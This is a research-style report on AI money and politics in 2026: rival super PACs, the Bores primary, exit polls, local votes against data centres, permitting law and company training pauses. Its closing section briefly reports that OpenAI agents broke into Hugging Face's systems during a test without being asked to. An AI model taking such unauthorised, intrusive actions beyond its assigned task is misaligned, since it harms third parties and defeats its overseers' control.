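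Campaign money can also make politicians afraid to support AI restraint. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The Argument describes how Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, $10 million against the Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman. All three lost, which gave other candidates a reason to avoid the subject of cryptocurrency. A super PAC does not need to change voters' minds about cryptocurrency to have this effect, because it can attack a candidate over any issue.

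Money can also buy goodwill from politicians who would have won anyway. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

### The two funding networks

Leading the Future, which copied Fairshake's model, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave a combined $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), the network opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". It wants light federal regulation that would override state AI laws, known as preemption.

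Public First, which is not the polling firm of the same name, launched a few months later to oppose it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the network, which wants stricter rules. Dario Amodei gave $1 million. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), his company, Anthropic, gave millions more to an associated non-profit on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

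Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. A smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, joined the pro-regulation side in June 2026.

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) wrote in November that Bores was far from the front of a crowded field when the attacks began. Being the first target of a $100 million campaign made him much better known.

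The network spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First about $15 million for him. On 23 June 2026 he came second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had no large AI donor, though former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him.

Bores therefore lost with almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him. That is evidence against the view that Leading the Future caused his defeat, and against the view that enough pro-regulation money can elect a candidate who supports regulation. The winner, Lasher, had also supported regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and backed a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

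Leading the Future may have cared less about the seat than about warning other legislators. The warning was muddled, since the attack also brought Bores fame and $15 million in help. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a non-profit that favours regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network intervened, and that the backlash had taken him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. In a press report reposted by Encode AI, a person familiar with the network's strategy thought it unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. Still, a state legislator considering an AI bill might notice that the best-known author of one lost, and might not count on getting $15 million in help.

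Other results were also mixed. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate race after campaigning against AI super PAC money. Also in Utah, Representative Blake Moore, who had not opposed a huge data centre project, beat a Republican challenger who had made the project a central issue.

### Brockman's withdrawn donation

The fight had a more definite effect inside OpenAI. At a meeting in May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, about its relationship with Leading the Future, according to Inc. (2026). Lehane had previously told WIRED that he helped set up the super PAC. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June staff saw a preview of a company blog post about political activity. In the published version, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*,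 OpenAI said that the Brockmans were acting in a personal capacity and that "no outside political group" spoke for the company.

Ten days after the post, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". Leading the Future had announced that the couple would give $50 million in total, so he was backing out of a second $25 million. According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, the public learned of this only when the New York Times obtained the message in September.

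NDTV Profit attributes the withdrawal to employees' anger after the Bores race, but the dates suggest that Brockman sent his message before the primary. If OpenAI published the post soon after the preview, he sent the message around the middle of June, so the months of attacks on Bores could have prompted it but the defeat could not. The second donation was also overdue by then, because Leading the Future had expected it in the first quarter. Employees may have persuaded Brockman to stop, or he may already have been putting off the decision when their objections settled it.

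Stan also reports that some OpenAI employees pledged in July to give Guardrails Alliance a total of over $200,000. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from the network and said he would not give again. The same month, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, took Brockman's decision as proof that "the pressure is working", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. It probably was, but employees have leverage that ordinary voters lack, because an AI company depends on a few thousand people whom its rivals would gladly hire. Even without the $25 million, the network finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet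 lost in South Carolina*.

### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws, won House seats with support from Public First. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign. Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate from Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott in Texas. Both had campaigned hard against data centres. On the same day, voters chose to limit data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

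Leading the Future's worst defeat was in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. The Republican senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, reportedly put just over $2 million behind Graham. Reports that also include Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to it, put the total at $4.8 million.

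Not every candidate with industry support lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Leading the Future spent over $300,000 supporting the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz in his primary, and that he won a hotly contested seat in November.

### How much the networks spent

Published totals for AI spending differ by more than a factor of two, mostly because they count different things.

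| Account | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Rogelberg, 26 June | All AI-related super PACs so far | Over $50 million |
| Sledge, 29 October | The two main networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| Stan, 5 November | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| NDTV Profit, after the election | Leading the Future (at least $54 million) and Public First (over $63 million) | Over $117 million |

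The $79 million figure comes from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Her article *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts combined crypto and AI spending at $250 million and crypto spending alone at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. This checks the arithmetic but does not independently confirm the figure, because both sources are White's.

NDTV Profit's figure for Public First comes from the group itself. The networks' totals include some spending outside congressional races, such as more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor. Staff and polling may explain part of the remaining gap. The $79 million figure is better for comparing congressional races.

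Estimates of spending on the Bores race differ for similar reasons. Rogelberg's $27 million total includes every pro-safety super PAC, which together spent $19 million supporting Bores. Sledge counts only the two main networks and gets $21.3 million from federal filings, slightly less than the $23 million that the usual figures of $8 million and $15 million add up to.

Leading the Future paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which made its spending harder to trace. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained that this hid which consultants and advertisers received the money. The Federal Election Commission lacked the quorum to act on the complaint, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future has called its tactics legal.

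### Why the win rates say little

When NDTV Profit counted, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed had won (85%), with two races still undecided. Public First had backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 had won (59%). This looks like a clear victory for the opponents of strict regulation.

But a network can have a high win rate without affecting any election. Suppose it gives money to 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. If the money makes no difference, about 39 of the first group and four of the second should win, for a total of 43 out of 48, or 90%. These odds are invented, but they illustrate why a donor who mostly backs favourites should expect a win rate of about 85%.

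White found the same pattern in Fairshake's real results. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. A spokesman advertised a success rate of roughly 92%, although about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent had backed losing candidates.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays reporting by WIRED. Besides Graham, the losers included Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who each received more than $500,000 in support. Public First's 59% win rate is also a poor measure of influence, because it backed only 17 candidates, so one more win would have raised the rate by six points, and some of those candidates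 were incumbents too.

Campaign money may matter a great deal even in a safe seat, because in a district that always elects a Democrat, the primary chooses the member of Congress. Public First spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly beat a progressive challenger in the March primary and then faced little risk in November. In an Illinois primary that month, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent over $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., and another AI-backed group spent about $1 million against him. Jackson lost to Donna Miller, according to Fortune (2026). A fair test of the money's effect would compare each candidate's result, in primaries as well as general elections, with forecasts made before the spending began.

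Even a decisive contribution does not guarantee how a member of Congress will vote. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI after his win. Byron Donalds, the Florida candidate for governor who received $2 million from the network, endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. The goodwill a contribution earns could still help donors later, when a committee is settling the details of a bill. According to Common Dreams, the Lever found that all five members of a House Democratic commission on AI had received outsized support from AI-linked donors and super PACs.

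### What the exit polls measured

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in the NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Many commentators quoted the combined 56%. Two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it.

News outlets described the subject of the first question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin write "data centers", and the Daily Caller News Foundation writes "AI and data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. American networks often share exit-poll interviews, so the CBS result may not be a separate confirmation. Under any of these descriptions, a person worried only about electricity bills could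 answer "crucial". The 56% is therefore poor evidence of voters' views on frontier AI, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) has a more accurate headline than the articles that called the election a vote on AI.

Another pollster, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican firm Cygnal, got a very different number. He said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" when his firm asked what had driven people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

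NBC's 56% and Cygnal's 1% can both be right, because someone who was furious about a local data centre but voted mainly over the cost of living would count only in NBC's figure. Cygnal's respondents still put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Polls before the election had also shown that voters had strong preferences about AI but gave it low priority. Rogelberg reports, for example, that Blue Rose Research found AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

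Some anger about data centres may have been counted under the cost of living, as with Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. Lori Lodes, the president of the campaign group Climate Power, said data centres "really defined affordability" for people. An exit poll that Climate Power commissioned from Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power had urged candidates to use the issue, so it had an obvious interest in that result.

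### AI or a general swing?

The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and in 2026 the Republicans had problems much larger than AI. Voters' main concerns were the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy. Senate seats changed hands in Kansas, North Carolina, Iowa, Maine, Ohio, Texas and South Carolina, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Humiliated as $500M Midterm Gamble Backfires*.

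Graham's defeat looks less remarkable beside the Texas result. She received 46.5% of the vote, so Andrews can have won by at most seven points, a swing of no more than 25 points from Trump's margin in 2024. In Texas, which Trump had won by almost 14 points, the Republican Ken Paxton was 12 points behind with most votes counted, a swing of nearly 26. Paxton had changed his position on data centres as the backlash grew, yet he did about as badly as Graham, who had Leading the Future's money. The comparison is crude, since candidates differ in many ways and a late change of position may not convince voters, but it suggests that Graham's defeat can be explained without AI.

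The other Republicans' results also suggest that voters chose mainly by party. In the closest races, most Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, according to a Fortune tally cited by Stan. If voters had chosen mainly by candidates' positions on AI, the Republicans whom Public First backed should have done better. CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates.

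There is some evidence on the other side. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults. Of those who opposed data centres in their communities, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the analysis accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, so the link is not just due to Democrats disliking data centres more. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether people's opposition or their voting choice came first. Someone who had already decided to vote against Trump's party might have turned against data centres because Trump praised them.

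Republicans' own warnings are harder to dismiss, because the party had no reason to exaggerate the problem. Before Senator Jon Husted of Ohio lost to Brown, the party's Senate campaign committee called data centres an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". After the election, the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said the party's message about beating China had not resonated where it needed to.

Data centres probably added to a swing that had other main causes, and perhaps decided some close races. To estimate the effect, researchers would have to compare similar districts with and without a disputed project, because they cannot infer it from a national majority in an exit poll.

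### What each side concluded, and whose money it was

Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" and expected AI safety to become a test for candidates of both parties in 2028. Leading the Future pointed to the winning candidates it had backed. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", four more than the Democrats have. The network plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

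Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Several observers thought Leading the Future had stayed out of competitive races because the public had turned against AI. But Public First, whose message was the popular one, also spent nothing on the general election until the last days of October, and then about $1.1 million. Leading the Future's own explanation is self-serving but fits both networks. It told reporters that money goes further in primaries, where candidates are less well known and still forming their views on AI.

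Critics of Public First object that its money comes partly from the industry it wants to regulate. Anthropic could benefit from rules that it already follows and its rivals do not. Kovacevich argued that Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not been promoting state AI laws. Anthropic's ban on using its gift for elections only partly answers the objection about funding, because the gift can pay for a non-profit's other work and free up other donations. However, rules on frontier AI would also bind Anthropic, and a company's support does not make a safety requirement a bad one.

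The objection is stronger against using the campaign as evidence for Suleyman's claim that citizens must force containment. Two groups of AI investors and executives spent more than $20 million on one Manhattan primary, and a candidate neither group backed won. Public First may help pass stricter rules, but its spending is better evidence of a division within the industry than of a public movement. Guardrails Alliance is more independent of the companies, though some of its money comes from OpenAI's staff. It spent more than $1 million opposing Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him.

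## Local opposition to data centres

In November 2026, residents of several dozen American towns voted on whether companies could build data centres near them. Data centres house the servers that train and run AI models, as well as those behind video streaming and most of the internet. Opponents nearly always won, and most of their victories were legally binding, whereas PauseAI and ControlAI have yet to win a binding limit on any AI model.

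### Why residents could act

People living near a data centre can object to it without understanding AI. They can hear the noise, see farmland disappear, and compare this year's electricity bill with last year's. According to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026), the American price of a kilowatt-hour rose by more than 6% in a year and 39% in five years. Data centres are only one cause, but residents can connect a higher bill to a building much more easily than they can judge whether a future model will escape human control.

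Residents can also put direct pressure on the officials who decide, because a developer usually needs a town to rezone land, grant a permit or offer a tax break. In November 2025 the city commission of Piqua, Ohio, approved a data centre project for Meta. A year later, voters removed three commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*.

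Residents could use legal powers that existed long before AI, such as zoning votes, amendments to city charters and, in some states, elections for the officials who regulate electricity prices. Two Democrats won seats on Georgia's utility commission in 2025. One of them, Peter Hubbard, said data centres were a very close second to affordability among voters' concerns, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). A town can use these powers without defining superintelligence or proving that anything is dangerous. Several Ohio cities, for example, banned data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, a limit engineers can measure.

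Local measures can also be blocked at fewer points than bills in Congress. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives, so residents did not have to persuade a council to propose them.

### From a proposal to a ban in Upper Sandusky

Smartland Energy proposed a project worth nearly $1 billion in Upper Sandusky, a small city in north-west Ohio. A 150-megawatt gas power plant on 46 acres would sell electricity directly to a possible data centre on 100 acres next door. Smartland did not intend to build or run the data centre, and it pointed out that whoever did would still need the city's approval.

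Opponents organised against data centres in general rather than waiting to fight that application. The organisers, including Angela Huffman, president of the campaign group Farm Action, warned about the effects on farmland and local infrastructure. Huffman also objected to tax incentives for developers and to how little say the public had.

They backed an amendment to the city charter, the local equivalent of a constitution. A charter amendment is harder to undo than an ordinary council rule. On 3 November nearly 77% of voters approved it, banning data centres within the city limits. The ban leaves the power plant without its intended customer next door. Smartland said it respected the democratic process and would take time to evaluate the outcome.

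A statewide coalition of lawyers and other residents helped more than a dozen Ohio communities draft ballot language on data centres, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Nine communities passed measures based on a proposal by the campaign group Conserve Ohio, which wants to add a 25-megawatt limit to the state constitution in 2027.

Upper Sandusky voted before any data centre had approval, but residents elsewhere were often too late. State law in many cases protects a developer's "vested rights" in a project that officials have already approved, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. WVXU expected Ohio projects that already had permits to go ahead largely as planned, so Piqua's voters may have removed three commissioners without stopping Meta's project.

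The same thing happened in Wisconsin. In April about two-thirds of voters in Port Washington chose to give residents more power over development incentives, but Oracle's $15 billion campus there was already under construction. *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026) describes a broader measure in Janesville. Almost 63% of voters there chose to require a referendum on any plan worth more than $450 million for the site of an old General Motors plant, where a proposed data centre had already failed. The measure also covers factories and housing, so business groups warned that it would drive investment elsewhere.

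### What passed in November

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down the 41 data centre measures that the election website Ballotpedia counted. Voters approved 27 limits or statements of opposition, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria in Maine. They defeated 13 measures that favoured development, four of which would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

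Other outlets counted differently. NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities had voted for restrictions, Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reported 44 restrictive measures, and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures on the ballot. Some of these totals came out before officials had finished counting, and trackers defined data-centre measures differently. Ballotpedia's number is the most useful because its categories add up to its total.

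Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, so Mother Jones overstated the result when it wrote that voters everywhere except Harwood had banned construction or halted all planned facilities. In Joliet, Illinois, for example, nearly 80% of voters said no to data centres, but the question was advisory (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). Residents won 31 legally binding contests.

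*The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, counts only 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restrictions on data centres. Towns are more likely to hold such a vote where opponents have already organised, so the 77% may overstate national opposition. An Ohio Northern University poll found that 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities. But a national Heatmap survey, cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), found 75% opposed, so the overstatement could be slight.

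### Moratoria and stalled projects

Councils and governors have also acted without a public vote. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists local governments that adopted moratoria before any developer had applied. Santa Fe County in New Mexico stopped new construction for 18 months while it wrote rules. Independence County in Arkansas imposed a moratorium through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

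Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoria in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. In Texas, Greg Abbott's August pause stopped new grid connections during a state audit. This restricts companies less than a construction ban would, because they may be able to generate their own electricity. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised an immediate moratorium on approvals and construction.

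Most published totals for blocked projects come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. The 2025 total below is from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026), and the second-quarter 2026 figures are from Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
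|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 17 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | Not given | $156 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The value of the projects that opponents held up fell by almost half between the first and second quarters of 2026. It was also lower than in the second quarter of 2025, even though opponents held up more than twice as many projects, so the typical project was much smaller.

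The totals also combine cancellations with delays. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* lists only $18 billion of the first $64 billion as cancelled projects. A delayed project may open just a few months late. Miquel Vila, who wrote the 2025 report, warned that opposition might appear to grow only because companies were proposing more projects and reporters were paying more attention. Data Center Watch also sells its detailed reports, although Vila says no client pays for the research.

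The number of opposition groups is a better sign of how far the movement has spread. Fortune (2026) reports an increase from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026. By September the estimate was only slightly higher, at 843, so the rapid growth seems to have paused. There were groups in every state except Hawaii.

### What residents object to

Data Center Watch's first summary lists opponents' concerns as higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Slade and colleagues cite a March Gallup poll in which 72% of respondents gave environmental or quality-of-life reasons. In Ohio, people told WVXU that they were already making hard choices about money and did not know what they would cut next if electricity prices kept rising.

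Many also resent learning about projects late. Stephanie Justice of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants data-centre projects to be more transparent, told Schulz that people were tired of hearing about them "way after the fact". Some companies have asked local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Tom's Hardware describes a data centre that used 29 million gallons of water over 15 months before low water pressure alerted its neighbours. Mother Jones connects the movement to older campaigns against pollution in Black neighbourhoods, including the fight over Elon Musk's xAI site in Memphis.

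The argument that data centres bring jobs comes mostly from the industry, and some voters doubt it. In Perry, Ohio, 87% of voters approved a rule that developers must post a bond to back their promises about jobs and tax revenue before they can receive tax incentives.

Neither Data Center Watch's list nor WVXU's account of Ohio includes the danger of AI itself. Huffman, who helped win the ban in Upper Sandusky, says she does not oppose artificial intelligence. Some residents surely worry about both data centres and AI, but a vote against a data centre is very weak evidence that the voter wants to limit frontier models.

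### Do these limits slow frontier AI?

Tom's Hardware compares the $68 billion of projects held up in the second quarter with the $745 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to invest in 2026. Adding the projects disrupted in the first quarter brings the total to about $198 billion, or 27% of that expected investment. The real effect must be much smaller, because a project's value covers several years of construction, many of the projects were only delayed, and some may appear in both quarters.

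Showing that local opposition had slowed frontier AI would require an example of a company that delayed training a model, or made it smaller, because it had lost a site. Data Center Watch counts projects, so its totals cannot show whether this has happened.

A 25-megawatt limit keeps the largest AI facilities out of a town, but a developer needs only one place that will accept them. Meta has arranged 7 gigawatts of power for its Hyperion site in Louisiana, 280 times the limit in those Ohio cities. The site can even be in a neighbouring town. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, where Superior's rules do not apply.

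State limits are harder to avoid. Slade and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, say that six governors who support moratoria won in November, threatening 41% of the data centres awaiting construction in America. If those governors keep their promises, they could affect far more capacity than all the town votes combined. Companies might then try to build abroad, where they could have trouble getting chips. Crowell & Moring says in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that Congress may restrict exports of AI chips before the new members take their seats.

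Data centres can generate power on site when grid connections are scarce, and the National Law Review suggests this as a response to voters' worries about electricity demand. But on-site generation would not avoid a cap on a building's total demand, and it creates new reasons to object. Musk's Colossus 2 data centre drew criticism over 59 gas turbines that lacked permits, and Smartland's plan for Upper Sandusky also relied on gas.

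Companies that already have approved sites may gain from the restrictions. National Law Review expects existing data centres to face less new competition and perhaps charge higher rents. That would hurt smaller AI developers looking for space more than companies that already own plenty of it. So far, local opposition seems to be making expansion more difficult rather than capping it.

### Congress makes data centres pay and speeds up construction

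Senators from both parties introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 30 September 2026. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, and on 19 November passed it 62 to 33. The House passed it on 1 December and Trump signed it two days later, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

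One part of the law addresses the complaint about electricity bills. It requires the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, to set financial protections that apply to data centres needing more than 20 megawatts, as TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* reports. According to Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), a utility must obtain a financial guarantee or contribution before building the infrastructure for a new data centre, cannot pass the extra costs to other customers, and can keep recovering them if the data centre leaves. The law generally does not change arrangements that regulators have already approved.

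The rest of the law makes building easier. It sets deadlines of one or two years for federal environmental reviews. Opponents generally have 150 days to bring certain lawsuits, down from six years. A court that finds a flaw in an environmental review will usually send the review back to the agency but leave the project's approval in place. Hindustan Times' *US Senate passes bill to speed up, energy infrastructure projects* points out that the law does not address data centres' air pollution or water use.

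Oregon's two Democratic senators tried to add amendments, including a ban on data centres on public land, but Republicans, who still controlled the Senate, blocked them, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*. None of the provisions Sheppard describes overrides local zoning, so Upper Sandusky's ban should survive.

Two narrower bills, neither of which would limit what companies may train in data centres, had not become law by mid-November. Representative Greg Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure. Senator Mark Warner's bill would make them disclose their emissions and their use of water and energy, and would tie tax benefits to efficiency standards.

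### A constituency for AI law, or a detour into energy policy

Campaigners for AI restraint can hope that people who organise against a data centre will go on to question the AI development it supports. A few politicians have already linked the two issues. William Lawrence of Michigan centred his campaign for the House on local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new senator, has criticised data centres and proposed a ban on superintelligence. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear being "on the wrong side of voters" more than they feared pro-AI spending.

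Unlike the AI safety groups, the movement also has hundreds of local chapters and experience drafting measures, and it can point to officials who have lost their jobs. If even a small share of its supporters asked for limits on frontier models, legislators would hear from far more people than attend a PauseAI march.

Someone who objects to a higher electricity bill can get what they want without any limit on AI. With BAAJA, Congress responded to anger about data centres by changing who pays for the grid and making power plants easier to build. The White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) promoted the result as a way to "Get America Building Again". A company that pays its own grid costs and gets electricity sooner may be able to train larger models. Infrastructure for America, an industry group, responded to the November votes with a voluntary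 pledge on transparency, community investment and local power and water supplies, which also doesn't limit AI models.

At the federal level, the evidence so far favours the second view, though Congress passed BAAJA before any of the newly elected members took office. The law is unlikely to satisfy everyone who voted in November. It protects households from some of the costs of data centres, but it gives opponents, many of whom had complained about having too little say, less time to challenge federal approvals in court.

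## Pressure on the companies and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models in 2026, though no law required it to. Anthropic suspended riskier parts of its own training and later postponed its next model. PauseAI had been demanding a halt since 2023, but the dates and the companies' stated reasons suggest that these decisions resulted mainly from accidents and internal tests, not public pressure. Each company decided for itself when to start again.

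### Who can put pressure on a company

The largest consumer campaign, QuitGPT, urges people to cancel ChatGPT. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to anger over Greg Brockman's political donations and over the US immigration agency ICE using an OpenAI model to screen CVs. Neither had much to do with the speed of AI development. About 17,000 people had signed pledges at that stage. The campaign grew much faster after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, which had been in a dispute with Anthropic. According to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026), organisers claimed by early March that 1.5 million people had taken action. They later claimed 4.5 million.

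Those totals include many people who did not cancel a subscription. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that an intermediate figure of 2.5 million included people who had only promised to stop using the app or had shared news of the boycott. In the online discussion *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, one commenter noticed that only one of several tick boxes on the campaign's website meant "I cancelled my subscription". The commenter also wondered whether giving up the free version might help OpenAI by reducing its computing costs.

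In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers estimate that they directly caused over 200,000 cancellations. At $20 a month each, that would cost OpenAI about $48 million a year, which is not much for a company with more than 900 million weekly users. The organisers also claim to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time of the Pentagon deal, so this can't be checked against a market price. Their best evidence of influence is that Sam Altman reportedly told staff he had handled the deal badly, a much smaller concession than cancelling it. Customers who punish OpenAI by switching to a rival's chatbot also still fund the development of frontier AI.

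Companies also face pressure from their employees, who are harder to replace than customers. OpenAI's staff pressed Brockman over his super PAC money before he withdrew a second donation. Job candidates can apply similar pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He doesn't give an example of a practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

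This pressure comes from AI researchers, a small group with rare skills. They may share the public's worries, but a company that listens to them is responding to the job market for researchers.

Investors mostly want growth. Anthropic's stock market flotation on 19 November raised $81.3 billion and was the largest in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Shareholders might favour caution if they feared an accident would lead to lawsuits or a ban, but the companies did not cite investors as a reason for the year's pauses.

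Companies may also restrain themselves to protect their reputations or to prevent stricter rules. Executives rarely admit to the second motive, so the evidence for it is mostly the timing of their decisions.

### A broken promise and an accident

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have in place as its models become more capable. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

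The London march for a pause took place four days later. Steady public concern and a small protest movement were not enough to make Anthropic keep an earlier promise when doing so might have meant falling behind.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, though nobody had asked them to attack the company. Political scientists call this kind of accident a focusing event, because it suddenly draws public and political attention to a problem. The breach brought volunteers to PauseAI, but it affected the people who run AI companies more directly.

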